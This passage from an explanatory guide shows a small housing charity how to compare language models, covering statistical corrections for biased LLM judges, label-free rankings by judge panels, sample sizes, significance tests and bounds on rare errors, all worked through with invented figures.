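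The judge had a Youden's index of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction divides by the index, so a small index greatly magnifies any mistake in the error rates. The judge came from Mistral, which makes neither model, so using a judge from an unrelated company did not prevent this problem.

On maths questions, Gemma and Qwen were almost level and the judge's index was fairly similar for both. The correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that ruled out a tie. A small difference in the judge's behaviour is enough to produce a false winner when two models are close.

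Fiedler recommends measuring the index separately for each candidate before using one set of error rates for all of them. The solicitor must then score answers from every candidate, which removes most of the expected saving. The check is also weak in small samples. Even with 100 labelled answers each from A and B, the charity couldn't rule out a difference of 0.2 in the index.

### Prediction-powered inference

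If the solicitor has to score answers from every candidate anyway, prediction-powered inference makes better use of her verdicts. This method starts with her pass rate and uses the judge to adjust for luck in which answers she received. For each candidate,

estimate = solicitor's rate + w × (judge's rate on the other answers − judge's rate on the solicitor's answers)

The weight w determines how much the judge affects the estimate. If w is 0, the estimate is just the solicitor's rate. The basic version of the method sets w to 1.

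Suppose the solicitor also scores 100 of B's answers and passes 63 (an invented figure). The judge passes 77 of the same 100 and 75% of B's other 400. The solicitor's sample was apparently a little better than the rest, so the basic estimate is 63 + (75 − 77), or 61%. For A, the judge passes 66% of both groups, so the estimate remains 60%. B's lead, which was 15 points under the correction formula, falls to 1 point because this method uses the judge's record on B's own answers.

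The judge doesn't need to be unbiased. If it passes too many of B's answers, it does so in both groups, and the subtraction removes the excess. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is right on average for any fixed weight, even with a biased judge, and that a suitable weight makes it at least as precise as human verdicts alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that in large samples even the basic version is more precise than the correction formula, and their simulations gave the same result.

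The gain in precision can still be modest. For A, the solicitor's verdicts alone have a margin of about 9.6 points either way. Prediction-powered inference with a weight of 1 reduces this only to 9.5, but a weight of about 0.5, which is the best for this judge, reduces it to 8.0. Arawjo gives a formula for expressing such a gain as extra human verdicts:

effective verdicts = L ÷ (1 − r² × (1 − L/N))

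Here L is the number of answers the solicitor scored, N is the total number of answers and r is the correlation between her verdicts and the judge's. For A, r² is about 0.385, so her 100 verdicts are worth 100 ÷ (1 − 0.385 × 0.8), or about 145. The judge saves the charity a little over two hours of her time per candidate.

Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using if r² is at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6 for yes-or-no verdicts. If r² is below 0.2, or kappa is below about 0.4, the judge adds almost nothing. The charity's judge is close to the point where it becomes worth using.

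Scores from a judge with a higher kappa still need the correction. In one of Arawjo's simulations with a biased judge, kappa was 0.81, yet tests on the raw scores found a difference between equally good systems about 37% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. Kappa measures agreement on individual answers, and a judge can agree on most of them while its few errors all favour the same candidate. Scoring more answers then makes the false difference look more certain.

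Arawjo also constructed an example in which a student rewrites a feedback tool's instructions to make its comments plainer and shorter. Unknown to the student, the judge gives longer comments higher scores. Over 60 practice sessions, it scores the new version 0.08 points lower on a 25-point scale, which looks like a tie. The student then scores 15 outputs from each version by hand and finds high agreement with the judge. After the correction, which doesn't require the student to know about the length bias, the new version is 1.43 points ahead, close to the true gain of 1.5 that Arawjo built into the data.

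### Conditions for using it

Prediction-powered inference requires the solicitor to score a random sample of answers. If she scores mainly suspicious drafts, the pass rate in her sample will be too low and the estimate will usually be wrong. Lee and colleagues show that the older formula is less affected by this bias, because it uses the judge's error rates on good and bad answers separately. The labelled failures must still be typical. If most are blatant errors that volunteers had already spotted, the judge will catch more of them than it would of ordinary failures, and its specificity will look too high. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* proposes a more elaborate correction for unrepresentative samples, but the charity can avoid the problem by drawing its sample at random.

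Arawjo recommends at least 30 human verdicts for each model and reports no results for fewer than 15. When the candidates all answer the same enquiries, the solicitor should score the same enquiries for each one. The charity also has to decide the number of verdicts in advance. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which presents a software library for the method, notes that a confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed beforehand. If the charity kept requesting verdicts until B was ahead, the interval would overstate the evidence for B.

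When the model judge is poor, prediction-powered inference gives it little weight and relies mostly on the human verdicts. In Fiedler's biology test, where the judge was weak, the method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, probably because the labelled questions happened to favour Gemma. Only more human verdicts would have reduced that error.

If the solicitor has only five hours, the charity should give her 50 answers from A and 50 from B instead of 100 from A. With a judge of this quality and 500 answers per candidate, each set of 50 verdicts would give an estimate about as precise as 77 verdicts would without the judge. Each estimate would be less precise than with 100 verdicts, but neither would depend on the judge treating A and B alike.

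## Ranking models with no correct answers at all

An organisation may have to choose a model with no expert to ask, no reference answers and no benchmark close to the job. Suppose the charity wants to start advising people who live on houseboats. It has no guide to mooring rights and no past enquiries about them, and the law centre doesn't take such cases. The charity could still have language models write test questions, answer them and score one another's answers. The ranking can expose a clearly weak candidate. It is poor evidence for choosing between good ones, because several models can make the same mistake about the law and the scoring would not reveal it.

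### How CoEval works

Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *CoEval*, describe open-source software that produces such a ranking from a one-line description of the task. It works in five steps:

1. A model acting as teacher lists the ways in which cases can vary. For drug interactions, it chose the severity, the mechanism and the patient's circumstances.
2. The teacher writes a rubric.
3. The teacher writes questions with suggested answers, covering each kind of case.
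4. The candidates answer the questions.
5. A panel of judge models from different companies scores each answer, and the software converts the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

The simplest ranking uses each candidate's average score. CoEval can also weight the judges and the questions:

candidate's score = sum over questions of dᵢ × (sum over judges of wⱼ × sᵢⱼ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the score that judge j gives the candidate on question i. The judge's weight, wⱼ, is proportional to its average agreement with the rest of the panel. The question's weight, dᵢ, is proportional to the variance of the candidates' scores on it, so a question on which all candidates score the same has zero weight. In the examples below, each set of weights adds up to 1.

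Suppose three judges score the houseboat drafts (all figures invented). The scores of X and Y correlate at 0.6, those of X and Z at 0.2, and those of Y and Z at 0.1. Each judge's average correlation with the other two is 0.40 for X, 0.35 for Y and 0.15 for Z, which gives weights of 0.44, 0.39 and 0.17. If they score one draft 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the plain average is 0.63 and the weighted score is 0.74. The weighting improves the score if Z is careless, but moves it further from the truth if Z is the only judge to notice that the draft gives the wrong notice period.

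The question weights can have an even larger effect. The next table shows the panel's scores for three candidates on three questions.

| | A | B | C | Variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Question 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.060 | 0.90 |
| Question 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.007 | 0.10 |
| Plain average | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.60 | | |
| Weighted score | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.33 | | |

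A and B have almost the same plain average, but A is far ahead when Question 2 counts for nine-tenths of the result. If the teacher wrote that question badly, or the judges misread it, A's lead is not real. A longer test spreads the weight over more questions, though nearly half the questions in Apartsin and Aperstein's main test still had almost no weight.

### Tests against known answers

That main test ranked thirteen models, from GPT-4o down to the tiny Llama 3.2 1B, on science and reasoning questions. The weighted ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the models' true accuracy, compared with 0.88 for the plain average. A second rank correlation in the paper implies that weighting reduced the number of model pairs in the wrong order from about nine to about five, out of 78. Much of that small gain could be luck. Both correlations are also higher than they would be for models closer in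 ability.

The weighting does protect against a useless judge. When Apartsin and Aperstein added a judge that scored at random, the plain average fell to 0.85, while the weighted ranking stayed at 0.95 and gave the new judge no weight.

The checks against known answers used questions from public datasets, so they test CoEval's scoring but not the questions it writes. The judges probably knew most of the answers, but they may not know the answers to questions about mooring rights. In one of these checks, judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored 573 answers, and each judge's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with correctness. All three gave identical verdicts, even where they disagreed with the answer key, so the panel did no better than any one of them. The judges may have been right in some of those cases, because exact matching can reject a correct answer that is worded differently.

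Results were much weaker on 900 answers to coding and summarising tasks, where the judges' scores were compared with BLEU and BERTScore, which measure how closely a text resembles a reference. The four judges' correlations with these measures ranged from −0.04 to 0.31. The panel's plain average reached 0.238 and its weighted average 0.246. On the summaries alone, the panel reached about 0.23, about level with a single GPT-4o judge at 0.26. Resemblance to a reference is a crude measure of quality, so the judges may be better than these correlations suggest, but the correlations aren't evidence that the judges are good.

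Apartsin and Aperstein argue that a buyer without labels cannot know which judge is worst, and that a panel avoids relying on that judge alone. This is the best argument for a panel. Averaging can also cancel opposite biases. In another of their tests, one judge favoured long answers and another favoured short ones, and the panel's average had almost no correlation with length.

Adding judges who disagree with the rest can make a panel less reliable. Two selected judges had a reliability of 0.70, which fell to 0.45 with a third judge and 0.40 with a fourth. Apartsin and Aperstein added the judges in order of agreement, so the first two were bound to look most reliable. Because reliability here means only consistency between judges, two judges with the same bias would have looked just as reliable.

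### Three winners in four domains

CoEval's most practical claim is that different jobs need different models. The software generated 25 questions in each of four domains, and six models answered them. GPT-4o mini came first in clinical reasoning and code explanation, Gemini Flash in legal analysis, and Claude 3.5 Haiku in maths, though these models are now old.

Luck in the choice of questions doesn't explain all of this divergence. When Apartsin and Aperstein redrew the questions at random 2,000 times, Gemini Flash led legal analysis every time, and GPT-4o mini almost never led maths. But GPT-4o mini led code explanation in only 60% of the draws, so a different set of 25 questions could easily have produced a different winner.

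Redrawing the questions cannot reveal a mistake that the judges make consistently. The judges came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and so did all three winners. Each of the three judges scored all six candidates on all 100 questions, for a total of 1,800 verdicts, so each also scored its own company's models. CoEval can discard a judge's verdicts on its own company's models, and doing so in other tests changed no ranking and moved scores by at most 0.016. The winners may have been the strongest candidates, since the others were two small open-weight models and the ageing GPT-3.5 Turbo, but nobody can check this without correct answers.

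Relying on a general ranking also seems to do little harm. Gemini Flash had the best average across the four domains but ranked first in only one, which Apartsin and Aperstein present as a warning against leaderboards. However, it never ranked below third, and a buyer who shortlisted the top three models by average would have included the winner in every domain.

### When judges make the same mistakes

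Weighting judges by agreement works only if most of the panel is right. In Apartsin and Aperstein's own tests, adding six random judges to four competent ones did little harm, because random scores don't agree with anything. But adding five judges that shared one systematic error reversed the ranking, because those five became the consensus. They recommend choosing judges from different companies because they expect such judges to make different mistakes.

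Larger studies give that remedy only limited support. They estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6.

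Unanimous agreement was therefore weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seemed. All nine judges agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Many of the questions were ambiguous, so some of those errors are defensible readings, but the panel was also worth only about two independent votes on a separate test with settled answers. The best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel on every dataset, though Kohli needed the correct answers to identify it. An older method that infers each judge's reliability from the votes alone made the panel slightly worse on one dataset and slightly better on another.

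Stronger judges can share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each picked the better answer 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Among the strong models in the study, judges from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a clearer benefit from mixing model families when models checked product data for online shops. Error correlations averaged 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, though the 21 judge set-ups were still worth only 2.6 votes.

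Mixing strong judges with weaker open-weight ones makes a panel's errors more varied but doesn't necessarily reduce them. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, a mixed panel of eleven judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes and chose correctly 91.5% of the time. The three strong judges alone were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes but chose correctly 93.3% of the time.

### Other ways to weight judges without labels

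Several newer methods infer the judges' reliability and the candidates' ranking together, using only choices between pairs of answers. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, extend the Bradley–Terry model that preference arenas use. The chance that judge k prefers model i to model j becomes

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

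where sᵢ and sⱼ are the models' scores and γₖ measures how sharply the judge distinguishes between them. If γₖ is near zero, the judge is practically tossing a coin, and its votes have little influence.

On early Chatbot Arena data, this ranking correlated at 0.996 with the human voters' ranking, compared with 0.970 when every judge counted equally. Here too the models varied widely, from GPT-4 to LLaMA 13B. Xu and colleagues caution that γₖ measures a judge's agreement with the inferred ranking, not correctness. Their method assumes that judges err independently, which the studies of shared errors contradict.

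In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a very similar method. They also count circular preferences, where a judge prefers A's draft to B's, B's to C's and C's to A's. The charity could count these by hand as a warning sign, since judges with more of them tended to receive less weight. But the check catches only inconsistency, so a judge that always chose the longest draft would pass it.

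*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) addresses shared errors by separating the patterns common to judges' scores into quality and shared biases, such as a preference for long answers. This reduced errors by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks. The method normally assumes that the strongest shared pattern is quality. If every judge applied the same wrong rule about moorings, the method could count following that rule as part of quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers where the assumption may fail.

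### Screening judges for a dental-hygiene coach

A small organisation may learn more from looking for faults in its judges than from weighting them. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) set out a six-stage procedure and tried it on a model that coaches dental-hygiene students. In the main comparison, two candidate models, a version of Granite and a version of Qwen, each answered 200 invented scenarios. Three judges that can run on an organisation's own computers and two commercial ones scored the answers on seven qualities.

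The first stage defines those qualities, and the second checks for missing scores, scores outside the scale and judges that give everything the same score. The third compares each local judge with the two commercial judges. A local judge passes on a quality if its agreement with the commercial judges is not detectably lower than their agreement with each other, and it must pass on at least four of the seven qualities. Two local judges passed on six and the third on one. The test is lenient with small samples, because even a large difference may be undetectable, and it cannot detect errors that the commercial judges share.

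In the fourth stage, no judge clearly favoured its own family. The fifth stage tests whether the choice of candidate depends on the judge. Granite led in 29 of the 35 combinations of judge and quality, but these are not 35 separate tests, because the five judges read the same answers. Under the rule DeShong and colleagues had set, Granite's lead was not established on any quality.

They still preferred Granite, partly because 35 of Qwen's answers across the training runs hit the length limit, and nearly all of these trailed off into repeated, unrelated or made-up text. One local judge rated those answers almost as relevant as the rest. A volunteer with no dental knowledge would have found this fault within minutes by skimming the longest answers.

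The screening also identified answers that an expert should read. GPT-6.1 Sol marked 121 answers as containing invented claims, and it was the only judge to do so for 39 of them. It may have flagged answers too readily, or the other four judges may have missed real errors. The sixth stage, in which experts score answers without seeing the judges' marks, would help settle this but has not taken place.

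### When to use such a ranking, and what an expert adds

Before trying any of this, the charity should look for official guidance on moorings, because checking drafts against a reliable document is much easier.

If no such document exists, a label-free ranking is better than choosing by reputation when the gaps between scores are wide and mistakes do little harm. CoEval scored three candidates at 0.77, 0.68 and 0.50 on drug interactions, and all three judges agreed on the order. That would be a reasonable basis for dropping the last one. In clinical reasoning, the top two scored 0.873 and 0.864, which a buyer should treat as a tie. Neither result shows that any candidate is safe. The charity should not use a panel's scores as grounds for launching a service that gives advice on losing a home.

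Two hours with a lawyer who knows moorings would be more useful than extra judges. She could check 40 answers at three minutes each. Twenty should be a random sample of the answers that every judge passed. If 9% of those were wrong, as in the unanimous verdicts that Kohli studied, she would have about an 85% chance of finding at least one error. If she found none, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. The other twenty should be answers to the most heavily weighted questions and answers that only one judge failed, because errors there could change the ranking or expose a blind spot in the panel.

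Forty verdicts from the lawyer could reveal a judge whose scores strongly conflict with the lawyer's, but they could not show which of several decent judges is best. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted labels to measure the judges' shared errors and choose a voting rule. With enough human labels, software can also learn which judges to trust on which answers. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), one such system's scores had a correlation of 0.50 with people's ratings of completeness, while no single judge exceeded 0.37.

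A small check by a human expert sometimes supports the model judges' scores. In *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how AI agents respond to computer break-ins, a security expert graded work at 60 randomly chosen checkpoints without seeing the scores from three model judges. The expert and the judges agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.94. They all used the same rubric for specific steps in an investigation, so the charity should expect less agreement on whole letters about an unfamiliar area of law.

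## How many test cases are enough to choose between models

One hundred test cases are usually enough to tell a good model from a poor one, but they rarely show which of two good models is better. Reliably comparing two models that differ by about six percentage points can take nearly 400 cases. Few small organisations can score that many, so they also need a sensible way to choose when the results are inconclusive.

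### The uncertainty in one pass rate

Suppose the charity collects 100 new enquiries, and the solicitor passes 75 of candidate B's drafts. All the charity's results in this section are invented and separate from the earlier ones. A different 100 enquiries would probably have given a slightly different score, because some batches contain more hard cases than others. A 95% confidence interval shows this uncertainty as a range. If the charity repeated the whole test many times and calculated a range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain B's true pass rate. For 75 passes in 100, the range is about 66% to 82%.

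That range comes from Wilson's formula, where p is the share of passes and n the number of cases:

[p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)] ÷ (1 + 3.84/n)

Many guides use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 66.5% to 83.5% here. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends it for benchmarks, which often have thousands of questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that it is unsafe with fewer than a few hundred cases. In that paper's simulations with 100 cases, the formula's "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

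The simple formula is least accurate for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model passes all 20 of its cases, the formula gives a range of 100% to 100%, though 20 cases can't prove a model perfect. Wilson's formula gives 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's formula or a Bayesian calculation, and Arawjo also favours Wilson's for tests of 15 to 100 cases. For a middling score on 100 cases, the simple formula and Wilson's differ so little that old work doesn't need redoing.

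Neither formula allows for a judge that passes bad drafts or for test cases unlike the real enquiries. Both also assume that the cases are independent, and near-duplicates break that assumption. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, gave a small model 100 maths problems at a time. When every problem came from a different template, the standard deviation of the score (how much it typically varies between tests) was 2.7 points. With ten templates and ten versions of each, it was 9.2 points.

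A standard formula from survey research converts such a set into an equivalent number of independent cases:

effective cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of versions from each source and r is the correlation between results on versions of the same source. Qiu estimated r at 0.74, so 100 maths problems from ten templates were as informative as only 100 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 13, chosen at random. For programming tasks taken from the same software project, r was about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two projects were as informative as about 26 chosen at random. Ten rewordings of one tenant's message are like maths problems made from one template. Ten deposit enquiries from different tenants are probably more like the programming tasks, so they lose much less information.

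### Comparing two models on the same cases

If B and C answered different enquiries, C might score higher only because its enquiries were easier. Giving both models the same enquiries removes that kind of luck. Suppose the solicitor also scores C's drafts for the same 100 enquiries.

| | C passes | C fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B passes | 69 | 6 | 75 |
| B fails | 12 | 13 | 25 |
| Total | 81 | 19 | 100 |

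C leads by 81 to 75. On 82 of the enquiries, both drafts passed or both failed, so those results don't help show which model is better. The evidence comes from the other 18 enquiries, of which C won 12 and B won 6.

McNemar's test treats each of those 18 as a coin toss. If the models were equally good, how often would 18 tosses split 12 to 6 or more unevenly? The answer, called the p-value, is

p = 2 × (chance of 6 or fewer heads in 18 tosses) = 2 × 31,180 ÷ 262,144 = 0.24

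A spreadsheet gives the same result with =2*BINOM.DIST(6,18,0.5,TRUE). Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in four, so the lead could easily be luck. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant only if p is below 0.05.

This is the exact version of the test, which *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses whenever fewer than 25 cases differ. Arawjo prefers a slightly less cautious version, the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. It gives a p-value of 0.17 here, which leads to the same conclusion. The exact test can never give a significant result when fewer than six cases differ, even if one model wins them all.

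A p-value of 0.24 doesn't show that the models are equal. An interval for the gap is more informative. Arawjo's simulations favoured a method by Bonett and Price, in which b and c are the numbers of cases that only B or only C passes:

g = (c − b) ÷ (n + 2)

interval = g ± 1.96 × √{[(b + c + 2)/(n + 2) − g²] ÷ (n + 2)}

With b = 6, c = 12 and n = 100, the interval runs from C being about 3 points worse than B to about 14 points better. This rules out a large advantage for B, but is consistent with either a tie or a substantial advantage for C.

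### The cost of detecting a small gap

How many cases would settle it? The usual standard is 80% power, which means that if the gap is real, four out of five tests of that size would find it significant. Let d be the share of cases on which the models get different verdicts and g the true gap between their pass rates. The number of shared cases is then

n = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²)]² ÷ g²

For d = 0.18 and g = 0.06, this gives about 390 cases. At three minutes an answer, the solicitor would need 39 hours to score both models on them. If the models answered different cases, each would need about 750, and the scoring would take 75 hours.

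Testing models on the same cases reduces the number of cases needed, by an amount that depends on how often the models succeed and fail together. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared 40 pairs of results from open-weight models. Separate sets of questions would have had to be 2.15 times as large as a shared set for the median pair, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39 across all pairs.

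Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. Detecting a three-point gap would take about 1,570 cases if the same share of verdicts differed. Miller's example for a three-point gap needs only 969 questions because it assumes graded scores that vary less than pass-or-fail verdicts. Kotawala found that even on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in a top ten were too small to detect with 80% power.

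Many online calculators assume that each model is tested on a separate set of cases, so they can be misleading when both models are tested on the same ones. Some users try to correct for this by multiplying the calculator's answer by one minus the correlation between the models' results. With several popular calculators, this gives about half the right number. In Kotawala's example, which compares pass rates of 65% and 60%, it gives 515 shared cases instead of the correct 1,028.

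The charity should put into the formula the smallest gap that would change its decision, not the gap it saw in a first test, because the observed six points could have come from a true gap of one point or twelve. Comparing all three candidates also takes three tests, and each could show a false winner by chance. Dividing the 0.05 threshold by three guards against this, but raises the number of cases needed by about a third, from 390 to 520.

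### When to take the cheaper model

The charity has to choose a model whether or not the difference is significant. A significance test guards against announcing a difference that isn't there, but the charity only needs to know which model is more likely to be better. Bowyer and colleagues point out that a Bayesian calculation can give this probability. If the charity starts with no opinion about how the 18 differing cases would split, C, which won 12 of them, has about a 92% chance of being the better model. That figure is too high if the charity had good reason beforehand to expect the two models to be nearly equal.

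Whether C is worth its price depends on what a faulty draft costs. Suppose correcting one takes a volunteer five extra minutes, and the charity values an hour of volunteers' time at £12, so each faulty draft costs £1. The lead at which a dearer model pays for itself is

break-even lead = difference in price per draft ÷ cost of correcting a faulty draft

C costs half a penny more than B, so it needs a lead of only half a point to justify the extra cost. Its observed lead is six points, which would save about two hours of correction a month for an extra £2. The charity should choose C, even though the lead is not statistically significant. A costs 5.5p more than B and would need a lead of 5.5 points, so if it were two points ahead, the charity should still choose B.

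In a tie, the charity should therefore choose the cheaper model if the more expensive model's lead is below the break-even point and the cheaper model does not make more of the dangerous errors. The case for the cheaper model is strongest when the whole interval for the lead lies below that point, because chance is then unlikely to have hidden a worthwhile difference. The £1 covers only faults that volunteers notice and correct, so the charity still has to judge the dangerous errors separately.

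### Rare but serious errors

If a model makes no dangerous errors in 100 cases, its true error rate could still be near 3%. The highest rate reasonably consistent with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is

highest rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

For 300 cases without an error, the limit is about 1%. For 100 cases, a single error raises the limit from 3% to about 4.7%. At 400 enquiries a month, a rate of 3% would mean 12 dangerous drafts each month.

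The sample size that matters is the number of test cases in which the error could have happened. The charity's 80 held-back cases include only 12 that need referral to the law centre the same day. A model that refers all 12 correctly could still miss up to 22% of such cases in service. The charity gets about 12 of these enquiries a month, so it could miss up to two or three emergencies monthly. Lowering the limit to 5% would require 59 same-day cases without a miss, which would take about five months to collect.

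Testing is much better at exposing an unsafe model than at proving a model safe. The charity has good reason to reject a model that misses three of the 12 cases, but even if a model misses none, volunteers should still check every message against the referral list.

### Repeated runs

Most models give a somewhat different answer each time they receive the same message. A model that notices a mention of bailiffs nine times out of ten in the last line of a tenant's message will probably pass a single test, but it has only a 59% chance of passing five in a row.

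*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in 136 groups of four similar versions. Each model answered every question six times. The best five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. With four attempts at each version in a group, the same five models would get all 16 answers right an estimated 86% of the time on average.

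Errors cluster on particular questions, so the fall from 97% to 86% is smaller than it would be if they occurred at random. In that case, 16 answers that were each 97% likely to be right would all be right only about 61% of the time. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

These figures don't predict how often a model will fail on housing letters, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Also, 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading images. On groups of text-only questions, the nine highest-ranked models got all 16 answers right 83% to 97% of the time. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, getting 91% of the original questions right, though nobody tested them repeatedly.

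The most useful finding for a buyer is that lowering the effort setting can reduce a model's consistency much more than its accuracy on single answers. At its lowest tested setting, GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy on single answers fell only from 97.8% to 94.9%, but its rate of getting all 16 right fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. Two of Google's models lost nothing at the lower setting. An organisation that wants to save money by using a lower setting should repeat its test at that setting, with several runs of the cases where an error would do most harm.

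Failing one version of a question only weakly predicted failing the others, whereas Qiu found that results on versions of the same maths problem were closely related. This is probably because Qiu used a small model, which either could or couldn't solve a given type of problem, while the strong models in the other study could nearly always solve the type but made mistakes on details. Rewording questions therefore helps to reveal inconsistency but is a poor way to enlarge a test set. The charity could test five versions of each of its 12 same-day messages, or run each message five times. The resulting 60 drafts would show whether a model is erratic, but they would not count as 60 separate cases in the formula for rare errors.

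Repeated runs also make an average score more precise, up to a point. In an example where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, Miller calculates that answering each question twice reduces the variance of the score (the square of its standard deviation) by a third, and answering each four times reduces it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds in this example. Doubling the number of questions takes the same amount of scoring as answering each one twice but halves the variance, so if the solicitor's time is limited, it is better used on new enquiries.

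Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature setting just to make its answers more consistent. Doing so changes the model's behaviour and can turn a case it would pass 60% of the time into one it always passes. The charity should test each candidate at the temperature setting it will use in practice.

### Choosing informative cases and stopping early

Researchers have tried to find the most informative test cases before an expert scores any. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses a second model to choose the questions most worth labelling. In one test, 144 chosen questions estimated a model's score as precisely as 200 random ones. The gains were largest when few questions could be labelled. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) covers active model selection, which looks for the examples most likely to show which of several models is best.

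Saving about a quarter this way takes some technical skill, but the charity can get a similar benefit with a spreadsheet. If B and C give the same deadline for the same enquiry, both are right or both are wrong, so that case can't separate them on deadlines. A volunteer can pick out the cases where the deadlines differ and send only those to the solicitor. If the deadlines differ in 30% of 390 cases, the solicitor needs about 12 hours instead of 39. This compares the models fairly on deadlines but doesn't give an overall pass rate for either.

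Stopping early can also save time, as long as the charity sets the stopping rule beforehand. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) warns against repeating an ordinary test until it gives a significant result. With five evenly spaced checks, the chance of declaring a winner between two equally good models rises from 5% to about 14%.

Some tests remain valid however often anyone looks at the results, but they need more cases. Kotawala found that one such test needed 2.15 times as many on MMLU-Pro. A small organisation can instead plan two checks and require p to be below 0.025 at each. Suppose the charity checks after 100 cases and again after 390. If C had won 15 of the 18 cases where the models differed, p would be 0.008, and the charity could stop after 100 cases and save the solicitor 29 hours. With the actual split of 12 to 6, it would have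 to continue or choose on cost. Stopping early saves the least time when the models are close, and *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of these methods, notes that such comparisons may need almost the full test.

### Trying many prompts and reporting the best

Trying many prompts and reporting the best score inflates the result, just as testing many private variants does on Arena. Suppose the charity writes ten prompts for candidate B, each with a true pass rate of 75%, and tries them all on the same 100 cases. If the results for any two prompts have a correlation of 0.5, the best prompt will typically score about 80%, or about 85% if there are only 20 cases. In actual use, that prompt will still pass only about 75% of the time.

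Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that it arises whenever someone uses the same labelled data both to choose a prompt and to report its performance. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured it in systems where a model rewrites its own prompt and keeps the best of several versions. The winning prompts' gains were smaller on fresh items than they had first appeared, and the difference was about what would be expected from random noise.

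This can also distort a comparison between models, because a candidate tested with more prompts has more chances to score well by luck. That is another reason to allow each candidate the same number of prompt revisions and to report only the scores on the held-back cases.

### Test-set sizes and what they can detect

The table below summarises these calculations for two models that answer the same cases. The detectable gaps assume 80% power and a significance threshold of 0.05. They also depend on how often the two models get different verdicts, so the table shows the gaps when verdicts differ on 18% of cases, as in the example, and on 30%. The figures for 50 cases are rough. The scoring time covers both models at three minutes an answer.

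| Shared cases | Margin on a pass rate near 75% | Detectable gap if 18% of verdicts differ | Detectable gap if 30% differ | Highest error rate after no errors | Scoring time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±12 points | 16 points | 21 points | 5.8% | 5 hours |
| 80 | ±9 points | 13 points | 17 points | 3.7% | 8 hours |
| 100 | ±8 points | 12 points | 15 points | 3.0% | 10 hours |
| 200 | ±6 points | 8 points | 11 points | 1.5% | 20 hours |
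| 400 | ±4 points | 6 points | 8 points | 0.7% | 40 hours |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 4 points | 5 points | 0.3% | 100 hours |

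## Choosing evaluation software and outside help

The charity can run its whole comparison in a spreadsheet. Evaluation software starts to save time when somebody has to repeat the test, and an outside tester can bring skills that the staff lack. But the charity still has to find the test cases and work out the right answers, which is most of the work.

### What the software does

An evaluation program stores the test cases, sends each one to every candidate model, applies the scoring rules, shows the responses side by side and keeps the results for later comparison. A spreadsheet can do all of this except send the test cases to the models.

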